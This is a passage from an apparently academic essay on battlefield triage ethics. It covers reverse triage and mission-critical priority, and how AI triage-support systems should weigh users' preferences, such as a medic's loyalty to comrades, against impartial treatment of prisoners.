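Gross defends this kind of priority on grounds of military necessity, separately from comradeship. While medical necessity concerns the needs of individual patients, military necessity concerns the interests of a whole state, which include territory, security and liberty as well as lives. When an army is short of both medicine and soldiers, Gross argues, medics may first treat those who can return to battle soonest, even though some treatable patients will die, because defeat would be worse. By the same reasoning, medics would treat wounded enemies last. Gross adds that medics seldom face this choice.

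### Return to duty as an aim of medicine

Armies have long expected their doctors to send soldiers back to the fight. Beam reproduces a 1985 US Army planning manual, written for a war with the Soviet Union, that told medical planners to maximise the return-to-duty rate and so conserve "the human component of the combat commander's weapons system". The 1994 edition ranked six aims to follow when priorities conflict, with saving lives third and returning soldiers to duty last.

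Current texts differ in how they describe triage. A U.S. Marine Corps training text lists three principles: do the greatest good for the greatest number of casualties, use resources efficiently, and "return personnel to duty as soon as possible". The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* defines triage by patients' need for immediate treatment or their likely benefit from it.

Returning soldiers to duty conflicts with treating the worst wounded first only when lightly and badly wounded soldiers need the same scarce resource, such as a surgeon or a drug. None of these passages tells a medic to dress a light wound while someone else bleeds to death. The two army manuals were for planners, who decide where to put staff and hospitals, and good planning can return many soldiers to duty without changing the order of treatment. In the older handbook that Beam reproduces, people with minor wounds go to a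 separate area, where staff without specialist training can look after them. Wissemann reports that 37% of more than 10,000 American casualties recorded between 2007 and 2020 were back on duty within 72 hours, without leaving the war zone.

### Penicillin in 1943

The usual historical example is penicillin. In Beam's version, the US military in North Africa gave its limited supply to soldiers with venereal disease instead of those with battle wounds, even though some of the wounded might die without it. It did so because the soldiers with venereal disease could return to the front, whereas the wounded could not, even with the drug.

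The fullest first-hand account is Howie's *Gonorrhoea a question of tactics* (1979), which recalls a debate at the British War Office in May 1943, when Howie was deputy director of army pathology. Some of the troops due to lead the invasion of Sicily had gonorrhoea that resisted the older sulphonamide drugs. Howard Florey, who had led the development of penicillin, and the surgeon Hugh Cairns opposed giving it to these troops. They argued that doctors already knew penicillin cured gonorrhoea but still had to learn how to use it on burns, head wounds and gas gangrene. They also warned that Parliament would ask why "scallywags" were getting a drug that wounded heroes were not.

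The question went to Downing Street, and the file came back with a note in green ink that the drug must be used "to the best military advantage". War Office staff took the note to be Churchill's. Major-General Leo Poole, the director of pathology, then advised giving the drug to the assault troops.

Howie wrote this 36 years later and says that nobody had traced the file. Staff at the time disagreed about the initials beside the note, which, as Howie remembers it, did not mention gonorrhoea. Gross dates the episode to 1942, a year before Howie's debate. An American popular history, Invention & Technology's *From Death Comes Life*, reports that the US Army considered curing venereal disease as good as adding a whole division. So it is credible that both armies valued penicillin for getting troops back to duty.

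The claim that wounded soldiers died as a result is much weaker. Howie describes no such death, and Florey and Cairns were in large part trying to protect research that would help later patients. Surgeons also used penicillin on soldiers wounded in Sicily.

The case was unusually favourable to military priority because the cure was quick and almost certain, the patients belonged to units with a specific task, and the army knew the invasion was coming. A medic who finds a drone operator with a cut hand rarely knows as much about what the operator's return to duty would achieve.

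### Why planners expect to need reverse triage

The US military has made little use of reverse triage. Beam writes that the modern US Army had never faced the extreme conditions that would call for it, though the German army accepted it in the Second World War. Baker and Strosberg's *Triage and Equality* (1992) likewise finds that armies have widely practised egalitarian triage and have used utilitarian triage only sporadically.

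Planners now think a war between major powers could change this. Pederson (2025), the surgeon of the US Army's I Corps, expects thousands of casualties in the opening days. Wissemann reports that a 2023 exercise, Talisman Sabre, predicted 8,500 casualties in 18 days among 30,000 troops. But Jay Baker, then the corps surgeon, told U.S. Indo-Pacific Command that the exercise produced tens of thousands of casualties and that nobody really had a plan for their care.

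Evacuation would also be slower. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces aimed to get the wounded to surgery within a "golden hour". Some officials now call that a "foregone luxury" in large-scale combat (DefenseScoop, 2026). *Military medicine in transparent large-scale combat operations* (Chevalley, Mattsson and Sandström, 2026) cites analyses that describe delays of 8 to 12 hours. In Ukraine, drones and missiles have pushed hospitals further from the front, and any vehicle that collects the wounded can reveal its route to the enemy.

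Butler's *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations*, a paper from a 2025 US Army ethics symposium, describes a shift towards "situational triage". The term comes from a 2022 article of that name by Brian Beldowicz and colleagues in the army journal *Military Review*. In Butler's account, soldiers who can return to duty fastest go ahead of those in the "immediate" category, on the reasoning that winning the war quickly is the best way to heal the most people.

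Butler and Wissemann both compare treating mission-critical personnel first to the first rule of battlefield first aid, which is to return fire before treating anyone. The comparison is only partly apt, because returning fire protects the casualty next to the medic from being shot again, while a casualty in a field hospital gets no such protection when the surgeon treats someone else who then leaves for a front many miles away.

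### Other meanings of "reverse triage"

Some arguments for "reverse triage" rest on saving more lives, not on mission value. Wissemann also uses the term for treating "delayed" casualties before "immediate" ones. Delayed casualties make up about 30% of the wounded and immediate casualties about 10%, so in theory this could save three times as many people.

That holds only if the delayed patients would otherwise die. Suppose the same staff and supplies could treat either ten immediate patients or thirty delayed ones. If going first raises each immediate patient's chance of survival by 60 percentage points, treating them first saves six lives. Each of the thirty delayed patients would have to gain more than 20 points for treating them first to save more. If waiting lowers their chances by only 5 points each, treating them first saves 1.5 lives and loses six. Long evacuation delays could change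 the result, because an immediate patient who cannot reach a surgeon for ten hours may gain little from being treated first.

An Australian Army analysis on The Cove, the army's professional development site, uses "pre-emptive reverse triage" in a different sense, to mean limiting care for the patients least likely to survive in order to save resources for later casualties with better prospects. Staff might, for example, cap the amount of blood any one casualty could receive. They might have to do this even when nobody else was waiting, and let a conscious patient with a survivable wound die.

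Both proposals rank patients by medical benefit and can do so without any information about their jobs. An army could accept either while rejecting priority for drone operators.

### What the drone operator's return must achieve

Treating C before the prisoner (A) or the allied soldier (D) lowers the expected number of survivors among the four casualties by 0.58. Lives saved therefore justify this order only if C's earlier return is expected to save more than 0.58 lives elsewhere.

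The case for treating C first depends on how much more C achieves by returning early than by returning late. If going first brings C back three hours sooner, C would have to save more than 0.19 lives an hour to justify treating C first. If another operator could do two-thirds of C's work in the meantime, the threshold would rise to 0.58 lives an hour, or more than one life every two hours. A drone team might meet that standard if it is the only protection for a platoon under attack, but almost certainly would not if it is flying routine patrols.

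The 0.58 also depends on C's treatment taking long enough for A's and D's chances to fall to the lower values. If C needs only a one-minute bandage, and the prisoner's chance falls by one point in that minute, C gains 2 points, which is more than the prisoner loses. The rule of medical benefit would then allow the medic to treat C first, whatever C's job. Mission value makes a difference only when C's treatment takes much longer or uses up something that another patient needs.

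Hardly anyone can make this calculation. The medic who sees the wounds may not know the battle plan, and the commander who knows the plan has not examined the patients. The commander is also more likely to be blamed for losing a position than for a prisoner's death. Neither can know what would have happened if C had come back three hours later.

### Whose lives count, and in which war

Drone operators often protect their comrades by helping to kill enemies. If C's return saves two comrades and kills five enemy soldiers, the total number of survivors falls by three, even before subtracting the 0.58. A defender of mission priority therefore has to leave enemy fighters out of the sum or give their lives less weight. One argument for doing so while they are fighting is that the law of war permits soldiers to attack them, but this argument does not apply to the prisoner, who is no longer fighting.

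Leaving the prisoner out would not help C much, because the allied soldier (D) would gain as much as the prisoner and the threshold would still be 0.58. It would fall to 0.38 only if D were also absent, because the best alternative would then be the rifleman (B), who gains 40 points.

The argument is fairer among soldiers of one army. Before a battle, no soldier knows whether they will be lightly or badly wounded, so all of them might accept a rule that returns the lightly wounded to duty first if it improves everyone's chances of coming home. A prisoner has no reason to accept that rule, because returning C to duty helps the prisoner's captors and may get the prisoner's friends killed.

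Gross and Butler both think the justice of the war matters. Gross argues that an oppressive regime cannot appeal to military necessity, because none of its military action is necessary. Butler considers situational triage easier to justify when an army has a just cause and fights justly. If the cause is unjust, C's quick return may contribute to more harm, which would add to the 0.58 instead of offsetting it.

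Uncertainty about whether the war is just therefore raises the threshold. Suppose C's return saves one innocent life if the war is just and takes one if it is not. Someone who is 75% sure that the war is just should expect a benefit of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 lives, which is less than 0.58. Soldiers on both sides of a war are often surer than that, so a rule that allowed only just armies to practise reverse triage would in effect allow every army to.

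A commander could reply that lives are not the only thing at stake. Commanders order attacks in which they expect people to die, and a country may reasonably accept deaths to stay free. This argument is serious and could outweigh a loss of 0.58, but it no longer rests on lives saved, and it gives the prisoner even less reason to accept the result.

### The comparison with health workers in a pandemic

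Civilian medicine sometimes gives priority to people because of the work they will do. In a pandemic, many people accept that nurses should get a scarce vaccine early, because they can then look after others. *Triage in a Pandemic* argues that equity and utility both have a place, and that how far each applies changes as the pandemic develops.

The battlefield equivalent of the nurse is a wounded medic. Suppose C is a medic with a light wound who can start work as soon as a colleague treats it. The two then treat A and D at the same time, though the short delay has cut each patient's chance of survival from 80% to 75%. With B still waiting, the expected number of survivors is 0.99 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 2.99, compared with 2.47 if the colleague had worked alone and started with A.

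Treating the medic first benefits the patients who wait, the prisoner as much as the ally. Treating C, the drone operator, first does nothing for them, except perhaps by protecting the aid station. The pandemic comparison therefore supports priority for medical personnel much better than it supports priority for fighters.

The case for treating mission-critical personnel first depends heavily on a quick recovery. A vaccinated nurse can keep working, but a nurse who needs a ventilator may be off work for weeks. By then the crisis may have passed, and the case for putting the nurse ahead of other patients would be much weaker. The same is true of a badly wounded pilot, however valuable the pilot was before the injury.

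### Morale, and when to begin

Hurst and Ray (2024), in *Reassessing reverse triage in future conflict*, accept that battlefield conditions may force medics into reverse triage, but object that it may conflict with humanitarian law. They also find that existing doctrine does not make clear when reverse triage would be appropriate or what steps staff should follow, and they worry about its psychological effect on medical staff and its effect on unit morale and cohesion.

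The objection about morale matters because it is based on the commander's own standard, combat effectiveness. Beam notes that good medical care is a "force multiplier", since soldiers take risks more readily if they trust that someone will look after them. If they learn that a serious wound puts them last, they may fight less willingly, and wounded soldiers may come to see each other as competitors. The Australian analysis starts from the idea that medical resources should maximise combat effectiveness, but concludes that the loss of trust could outweigh the efficiency gains. The Stanford surgeon Sherry Wren adds that the public's will to fight could weaken if people at home thought the army was neglecting their wounded children.

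These are predictions, and nobody in this debate offers measurements. Defeat also damages morale, and soldiers about to be overrun might prefer a rule that kept more of them fighting. But an army that counts the drone operator's extra hours as a benefit must also count the effect on every other soldier.

The lack of a starting rule is easier to fix. Armies already restrict who can authorise the expectant category, and they could also restrict who can order that mission-critical personnel be treated first. The Australian analysis recommends that medical and command authorities agree on ethical guidance before a war, so that clinicians do not have to settle these questions case by case. The guidance would also need a rule for ending the priority. Otherwise, an order issued while a line was collapsing could stay in force for weeks after the danger had passed, and patients could die for no military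 gain.

### Can return to duty be an urgent medical reason?

The law allows some choices that look like reverse triage. A medic may dress a light wound first if it takes a minute and does the others no real harm, and may treat delayed patients first if they stand to gain more in total. Treating a wounded medic first is less clearly allowed, because the reason for doing so is other patients' needs, but those needs are at least medical. The dispute is about patients whose only claim to priority is their military usefulness.

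Returning C to the front could be defended as serving a medical purpose in the long run, because victory prevents wounds, but the same defence would cover delivering more ammunition. If every military advantage counted as a medical reason, the word "medical" in the priority rule would exclude nothing.

Military necessity does not provide a better legal defence. Gross points out that it is often defined to include only methods that international law does not forbid, so it cannot make it lawful to treat patients in a forbidden order. Gross thinks necessity can sometimes justify breaking the law, but this is a moral claim. Butler similarly defends a "rule of salvage", which gives priority to soldiers who can return to the fight, while conceding that it conflicts with the law.

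Returning soldiers to duty is a lawful aim of treatment. The ICRC blog post *Requirement to provide medical care to one's own forces* discusses an army's duties to its own wounded. Its author told a reader that getting soldiers fit to fight is a "completely legitimate function" of a protected medical unit. A hospital can pursue that aim for all its patients without using it to decide whom to treat first.

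According to the same post, it is doubtful that medical staff are doing protected medical work when they help assess whether soldiers are ready for a mission. The post does not discuss triage, but a medic who ranks patients by military usefulness is doing something similar. If that work also counted as harmful to the enemy, the medic could lose special protection from attack. An army that wanted such rankings would do better not to involve its medics in making them.

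Read literally, the priority rule in Article 12 makes reverse triage unlawful even when all the patients belong to one army, because the rule also covers an army's own wounded. Beam mentions the conflict with Article 12 when discussing prisoners and civilians, whom reverse triage would put last. Soldiers could not make the practice lawful by agreeing to it in advance, because the First Geneva Convention does not let the wounded give up their rights. Hurst and Ray are more cautious, and call the practice "potentially incongruent" with the law. Reverse triage among an army's own troops is still easier to defend morally than reverse triage that also puts prisoners last. No enemy lost a place to the British troops with gonorrhoea, for example.

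### What an AI would have to estimate

In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems in Resource-Limited Environments to Save Lives*, Umlauf, Remley and colleagues argue that AI could help responders with the complex and repetitive triage decisions of a major war. A system could also combine the medic's knowledge of wounds with the commander's knowledge of the battle, which neither can easily do alone. Fitting the system to a commander's preferences would show how much weight the commander gives to the mission, but not how much any patient's return to duty would contribute to it.

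To estimate that for C, the system would need to know:

- how soon C could return if treated now, and if treated later;
- what C's unit will be doing in between, and who else could do C's job;
- how likely C is to change the result;
- how many lives depend on it, and whose.

Even the first item would be hard to supply. In 2026, DefenseScoop reported that American medics still used paper-based triage, so a system might not have an up-to-date record of C's injury. The other items depend on plans that change by the hour and are kept secret by commanders. Electronic warfare could cut the system off from both kinds of information when it mattered most.

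A developer without this information would probably use substitutes such as rank or job title. Using rank would bring back the privilege that Larrey ignored when he treated the worst hurt first. Using job title would give every drone operator the same priority, including one whose drones had all been shot down. The system might also credit C with everything a drone team achieves, rather than only with what the team would lose by waiting three hours for C.

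Small error rates would matter because real emergencies are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early return of a lightly wounded soldier would save five lives in 10 of 1,000 incidents and none in the other 990. Treating that soldier first loses 0.58 lives each time. If a system recognises nine of the ten emergencies, the net gain is 9 × (5 − 0.58) ≈ 39.8 lives. If it raises a false alarm in 5% of the other incidents, it loses 49.5 × 0.58 ≈ 28.7 lives, so the army still saves about 11 more lives than if it had never used mission value. With a 10% false alarm rate, the loss rises to 57.4 lives, and the army saves nearly 18 fewer lives than if it had never used mission value.

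The army would struggle to tell which of these systems it had. It could use hospital records to check whether patients survived as often as the system predicted, but not whether a position would have fallen without C. The commander could credit C's early return if the position held, or conclude that C should have gone back even sooner if it fell.

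## Which of a user's preferences should count

Even an exact prediction of what the drone operator's early return would achieve would not show how much that should matter compared with a prisoner's life. Someone has to decide that, and fitting a system to its user bases the decision on that user's preferences. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several rules for which preferences an AI should follow.

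Two hypothetical medics show where the rules differ. Both treat a rifleman before a prisoner who would gain more from going first. The unaware medic has never noticed this habit and would want to stop after seeing how it affects patients, while the committed medic would continue after seeing the same evidence.

| What the system should follow | Unaware medic's partiality | Committed medic's partiality |
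|---|---|---|
| The user's actual preferences, within the law | Reproduce where lawful | Reproduce where lawful |
| What the user would prefer if informed and reflective | Correct | Reproduce |
| The user's preferences, except for certain kinds | Depends on the motive | Depends on the motive |
| The norms of the user's role | Correct | Correct |
| Principles that everyone affected could accept | Correct | Correct |
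| The user's preferences, within bounds set by society | Depends on the bounds | Depends on the bounds |

### Actual preferences, within the law

The main reason to follow a user's actual preferences is that the medic or commander is accountable for the decision and the developer usually is not. The argument from trust also supports following them.

A person's actual preferences are less clear. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes a person's instructions, the intentions behind them and the preferences the person's behaviour reveals. These can conflict. A medic might tell the system to treat everyone by need, mean it, and still pick the comrade in most test scenarios. A system fitted to those choices would then go against the medic's instructions.

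Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences deserve much authority. Many sets of motives can explain the same behaviour, and emergencies are so rare that there is little behaviour to learn from. People also make choices that harm themselves, and some want to harm others. Studying what people do cannot establish what they ought to do, because they may be mistaken.

Under this rule, impartiality comes mostly from the legal limit. The law of war excludes loyalty as a reason for priority, so a system that followed the committed medic "within the law" would still treat the prisoner before the rifleman. The medic's preferences would decide only what the law leaves open, such as how to weigh severity against medical benefit. But the rule does not justify keeping the law as it is. If states repealed the ban on favouring their own wounded, a developer who followed actual preferences would have to start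 reproducing partiality.

### What the user would prefer on reflection

A system could instead follow the preferences its user would have if they were rational and well informed. To show why this might help, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, retell a story they heard from a transplant surgeon. The surgeon was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon had no time to read the patients' charts and presumably liked some patients more than others.

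Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want AI to predict the judgements people would make without ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. Their method starts with surveys and experiments to find out which features of patients people consider morally relevant. A model then learns from people's judgements about particular cases. Sinnott-Armstrong has worked on kidney allocation with the data scientist Jana Schaich Borg and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, and the three also wrote the book *Moral AI* (2024).

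American law has a precedent for appealing to what people would think if they were better informed, rather than what they currently think. Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would reject it if they knew more.

Correcting judgements in this way might leave some kinds of partiality in place. Many people in the kidney surveys thought transplant centres should consider a patient's record of violent crime, or misbehaviour that had caused the kidney disease. If people still held these judgements of merit when calm and well informed, the corrected system would keep them.

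Loyalty is different, because Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count favouritism towards family and friends as a bias, along with racial prejudice. Their method tries to predict the verdicts of an imagined ideal observer, who must be impartial. They argue that this requirement imposes no outside standard, since most people agree that bias distorts moral judgement and criticise others for it.

That defence works for the unaware medic but not for the committed one. Gross, for example, thinks comradeship creates real duties, so he would not accept that it distorts a medic's judgement. Predicting what he would think if he were impartial means predicting what he would think if he gave up his view. Impartiality may still be the right standard, but it does not come from Gross's own values.

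Without that requirement, informed preferences can be as partial as any others. Drawing on the philosopher David Hume, Gabriel argues that someone can have all the facts, reason well about how to get what they want, and still want to harm people.

Giubilini and Savulescu propose a compromise in *The artificial moral advisor*. Their adviser would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but would take account of the user's own principles. It might therefore tell the committed medic to treat the rifleman first. But if the medic's principle is that medics may put their comrades first, consistency requires the medic to accept that an enemy medic holding the rifleman prisoner could be advised to treat the enemy's own soldiers before him.

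### Telling a bias from a value

One way to distinguish a bias from a value is to show medics how their preference affects patients and ask whether they still endorse it. Suppose a medic faces 100 pairs like the rifleman and the prisoner, with the same chances of survival as before:

| Who goes first each time | Riflemen who survive | Prisoners who survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifleman | 90 | 20 | 110 |
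| Prisoner | 50 | 80 | 130 |

The unaware medic wants to change after seeing the totals. This medic's preference was a bias, and a system that corrects it does what the medic wants. The committed medic holds partiality as a value and thinks that saving 40 more comrades justifies losing 60 more prisoners. Other medics might favor comrades only to break ties. An affiliation score alone could not distinguish these medics, because it records what they chose but not whether they approve of those choices.

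Medics' answers may depend on how researchers present the facts. "Forty more of your comrades live" and "twenty fewer people live" both describe the first row of the table. A photograph of a dead friend and a prisoner's letter from home could sway the same medic in opposite directions. Both would add information, so the idea of an informed preference does not settle which to show. Medics may also give the answer they think their officers want to hear.

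A user's preferences can also change over time. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this happens for many reasons besides learning new facts, including a person's surroundings and deliberate choice. A medic might endorse impartial care in training and reject it after a year of losing friends. If the medic knew the relevant facts both times, the system cannot choose between the two preferences by following the better-informed one.

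Reflection could also make a system more partial. A medic who treats prisoners according to need merely out of habit or fear of punishment might conclude on reflection that comrades should have come first. A developer committed to informed preferences would then have to raise that medic's affiliation setting.

The test is still worth running because it can identify partiality that a medic would be glad to lose. But it shows only that a preference is really the medic's own, not that patients should suffer for it. A prisoner who dies because of a medic's preference is harmed just as much whether the medic considered it carefully or nobody noticed it.

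### Leaving some preferences out

Some philosophers would exclude certain preferences, even sincere ones. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi wanted society to satisfy people's preferences but to ignore antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that goodwill towards a person does not require helping the part of them that is hostile to others.

Wanting a comrade to live is not malicious, so Harsanyi's exclusion probably would not apply to the committed medic's loyalty, but it would apply to hatred of the prisoner. Since both motives lead the medic to treat the rifleman first, researchers would need another case to tell them apart, such as a prisoner and an unknown civilian with identical wounds. Loyalty to the unit gives no reason to prefer either, so a medic who always puts the prisoner second is probably acting on hostility or blame.

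The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting a wider group of preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he separated personal preferences, about what people get for themselves, from external preferences, about what others get. Counting external preferences in a social calculation gives some people extra weight because others like them. The rifleman gains 40 percentage points from going first and the prisoner gains 60. If the medic's wish to save the rifleman added 20 points to the rifleman's gain, the two would tie at 60, although their wounds had not changed. The prisoner may have just as many friends, but they are on the other side of the front and nobody has asked for their preferences.

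Taken literally, Dworkin's exclusion would remove too much, because all of a medic's preferences about triage concern what other people get, including a preference for saving the most lives. Dworkin was writing about how governments add up citizens' wishes, not about professional judgement. His argument applies to triage only as an objection to letting a patient's priority depend on who is fond of them.

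Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) defends ignoring some preferences as a way of respecting the people who hold them. People often have preferences they wish they lacked, or would not defend in public. Goodin also thinks that public decision-making launders preferences, because people have to offer reasons that others might accept. The unaware medic would probably welcome this. For the committed medic, the result depends on the audience, since loyalty to the unit is much easier to defend to the platoon than to the prisoner's family.

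### The norms of the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role instead of one person's preferences. They argue that developers already do something like this when they ask people to rate a chatbot's answers. Developers usually ask whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, not whether the rater enjoyed it, so the ratings are evidence about a standard.

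Researchers who fit triage systems could make the same distinction by asking medics separately whom they would treat first and whom anyone in their role should treat first. The answers may differ, as they did when Navarick and Moreno asked students about relatives and strangers.

Under this approach, it makes no difference whether the medic endorses the partiality. A teacher might stand by marking their daughter's exam generously, but marking software should still follow the marking scheme. If the norms of military medicine require treatment by clinical need, as NATO's doctrine does, the system should rank the prisoner first for both medics.

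People can dispute a role's norms, however. A military doctor is also an officer, and Dunford thinks the officer's oath should determine the order of treatment. An army could also rewrite its medical norms to favour its own troops, which would make a system that followed them partial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. On the more demanding version of their view, developers should be able to justify those standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Patients have an obvious stake, so an army could not set the standards by consulting only its officers and medics.

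### Principles that everyone affected could accept

Gabriel reaches a similar position because reasonable people disagree about morality. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else with evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful AI would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different values could fairly agree on, and considers three ways to find them.

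One test is the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Suppose someone is equally likely to be the rifleman or the prisoner. If the rifleman is treated first, their chance of survival is (90% + 20%) / 2 = 55%. If the prisoner is treated first, it is (50% + 80%) / 2 = 65%. Treating the prisoner first also raises the lower of the two patients' chances of survival from 20% to 50%.

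When the choice is between the prisoner and the allied soldier (D), people who worried about ending up in the worst position would prefer a coin toss to a rule that always put the prisoner second.

A defender of comradeship could object that the veil hides the friendships that create the medic's duty. But people behind it would still know that they were likely to have friends, and could choose a rule that lets medics favour their friends. They would also have to accept that rule even if they turned out to be a prisoner in a medic's care.

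Another way to decide which preferences should count is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights. Gabriel notes that these have support in many cultures, for different reasons, though people agree less on rights to goods such as health care than on protection from violence. Agreement is unusually broad on the treatment of wounded enemies, since every state has joined the Geneva Conventions.

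People could also vote on principles, which Gabriel thinks can make the principles legitimate as well as justified. The result would depend heavily on who votes. At the aid station, a platoon of 40 would outvote one prisoner. Gabriel warns that wide support within a society does not make an oppressive practice acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom a decision would harm most, or in some cases giving them a veto.

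Asking prisoners what they want would not be enough either. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept very little. Prisoners who expect to be treated last might not complain, but their silence would not show that the rule was fair.

Researchers remain interested in agreement among everyone affected. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a paper on learning principles from people's reasons, judges a set of principles partly by fairness and consensus, drawing on Rawls's idea that a constitution must be acceptable to everyone it governs. In a 2025 talk, *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel argued that following human intentions gives an AI too little guidance when it deals with several parties.

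People who agree that loyalty should not count could still disagree about what is fair. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A lottery could do this by giving the prisoner a 60% chance of going first and the rifleman 40%, matching their gains. The expected number of survivors would be 0.6 × 1.30 + 0.4 × 1.10 = 1.22, compared with 1.30 if the prisoner always went first. The lottery would probably break the legal rule, because there is a medical reason to treat the prisoner first, but it would give the rifleman a chance of going first without favouring anyone's friends.

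### Personalisation within bounds

Developers can follow users' preferences on some matters and not on others. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tiers of control for chatbots that adapt to individual users. In the top tier, the company that provides the model blocks whatever the law forbids. In the middle tier, that company or the one that builds the application adds its own restrictions and requirements. In the bottom tier, users set their preferences. No tier can override the one above it.

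In triage, the law of war would be the top tier and an army's medical doctrine the middle one. Medics could decide the rest, such as how to weigh the number of survivors against their later quality of life. A commander could add restrictions in the middle tier but could not turn on an affiliation setting that the top tier had blocked.

The tiers determine who can overrule whom, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open what belongs in each tier, beyond what the law already forbids. In a later version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals* (2024), they consider several philosophical guides but do not choose among them. One is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may do as they like unless they harm others.

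The harm principle suits a chatbot's tone, which mostly affects the user. It is less useful in triage, where nearly every preference pushes some patient back in the queue. A medic who treats the most severely wounded before those who would benefit most also makes someone wait. But this medic applies one standard to everybody, so a patient who loses out could have gained with different wounds. Under a rule that favors the medic's own side, a prisoner would lose out with almost any wounds.

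Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, place a similar limit on users' preferences. In their model, a machine first works out which features of each option matter morally, then which options are permissible, and then chooses one. Users' preferences may influence that choice if the preferences are morally insignificant and do not override moral constraints. A preference for starting with the nearer patient might qualify, but a preference for the ally over the prisoner would not, even when their wounds are identical, because prisoners would bear the greater risk every time.

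Personalisation can also make a bias harder to notice. Kirk and colleagues warn that a personalised model may reinforce what its user already believes. If the unaware medic's system recommended the rifleman every time, the medic might take this as independent confirmation, even though the system had learned the habit from the medic.

### Who may correct a clinician

The objections to correction are serious. Developers are not clinicians, nobody elected them, and they will not be at the aid station when a patient dies. Isaac Kohane, a medical informatics researcher at Harvard, argues in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) that many triage decisions have no single gold standard, because health professionals weigh urgency, overall benefit and cost to society differently. On this view, a developer who "corrects" a doctor may only be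 replacing one set of values with another.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values", although they mean a single powerful AI that tries to satisfy all of humanity's preferences. Triage carries the same danger on a smaller scale. A company that disliked a surgeon's view of quality of life could call it a bias and remove it, and thousands of patients would then receive care according to the company's view.

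A model already favours some choices over others before anyone fits it to a user, so leaving it uncorrected does not avoid the problem. Kohane compared the decisions of three leading models of 2024 with his own on 200 pairs of simulated patients. He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

| Model | Kappa without examples | Kappa after 100 example decisions |
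|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Showing the models how Kohane had decided other cases brought only GPT-4o's choices closer to his. These models are now old, and one doctor's choices are a narrow standard. But agreement was low before the models saw those cases, so a hospital that installed one of them without adjusting it would not have preserved its doctors' values in triage.

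The choice of user matters just as much. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports another of Kohane's examples, about a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. GPT-4 recommended treatment when a researcher asked it to assess the case as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing when asked to take the position of a health insurer. Similarly, a commander and a medic could get opposite rankings of the same casualties, each with a plausible medical explanation.

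Kohane thinks developers can and should adjust medical AI to local values, and his Human Values Project is testing how well models match the decisions of different communities. Such adjustment makes sense when communities disagree about cost or quality of life. It is more dangerous when a community believes outsiders should wait, because researchers are unlikely to ask the outsiders.

Developers also make moral choices when they follow users' preferences. They choose which attributes to measure, whose answers to copy and how to combine them. A developer who builds an affiliation setting, for example, has already decided that loyalty is a legitimate input. Baum and Slavkovik argue that adding up people's preferences moves moral decisions rather than avoiding them, often to places where they are harder to see.

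The best answer to the worry that developers lack a mandate is that states have already agreed to treat the wounded on medical grounds. A developer who keeps loyalty out of the ranking is carrying out that agreement and doesn't need a separate mandate. Clinicians have discretion because of their medical knowledge, so it doesn't extend to favouring patients they are fond of. Few hospitals would say that a transplant surgeon's discretion includes giving a kidney to a favourite patient.

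This justifies only a narrow correction. A developer can exclude a patient's affiliation from triage without ranking severity above expected benefit from treatment or deciding how much danger a medic should accept. Settling those questions too would overrule clinicians on matters where they have expertise and can reasonably disagree.

Defenders of partiality could reply that their view also falls within reasonable disagreement. Gross and Lazar have argued for it carefully, so it would be wrong to dismiss the committed medic as merely prejudiced. But respect for disagreement also protects the prisoner. A system that acts on the medic's view of comradeship imposes it on a prisoner who does not share it, just as correction imposes impartiality on the medic. The prisoner, who may die, also has more at stake than the medic, who loses a say in the order of treatment.

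Excluding loyalty would still leave clinicians with many decisions to make. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied, and cites evidence that they conflict or give no clear answer in a substantial share of the cases used to train AI systems. "Treat by medical need" is such a principle, so someone has to judge whether a patient who is deteriorating quickly but unlikely to survive needs the surgeon more than one who is stable but could lose a leg.

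Official standards can be wrong too. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices. In Iraq and Afghanistan, a system that enforced the coalition's eligibility rules would have "corrected" the hospital commanders who admitted civilians wounded by insurgents, even though those commanders were often less partial than the rules. For a correction to be legitimate, an army must not only approve it but also be able to justify it to the patients it turns away.

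## Ways to build a system that limits partiality

An army that can justify keeping loyalty out of triage, or limiting it, still needs a design that does so. A simple score makes the options easy to compare:

score = medical benefit + affiliation weight

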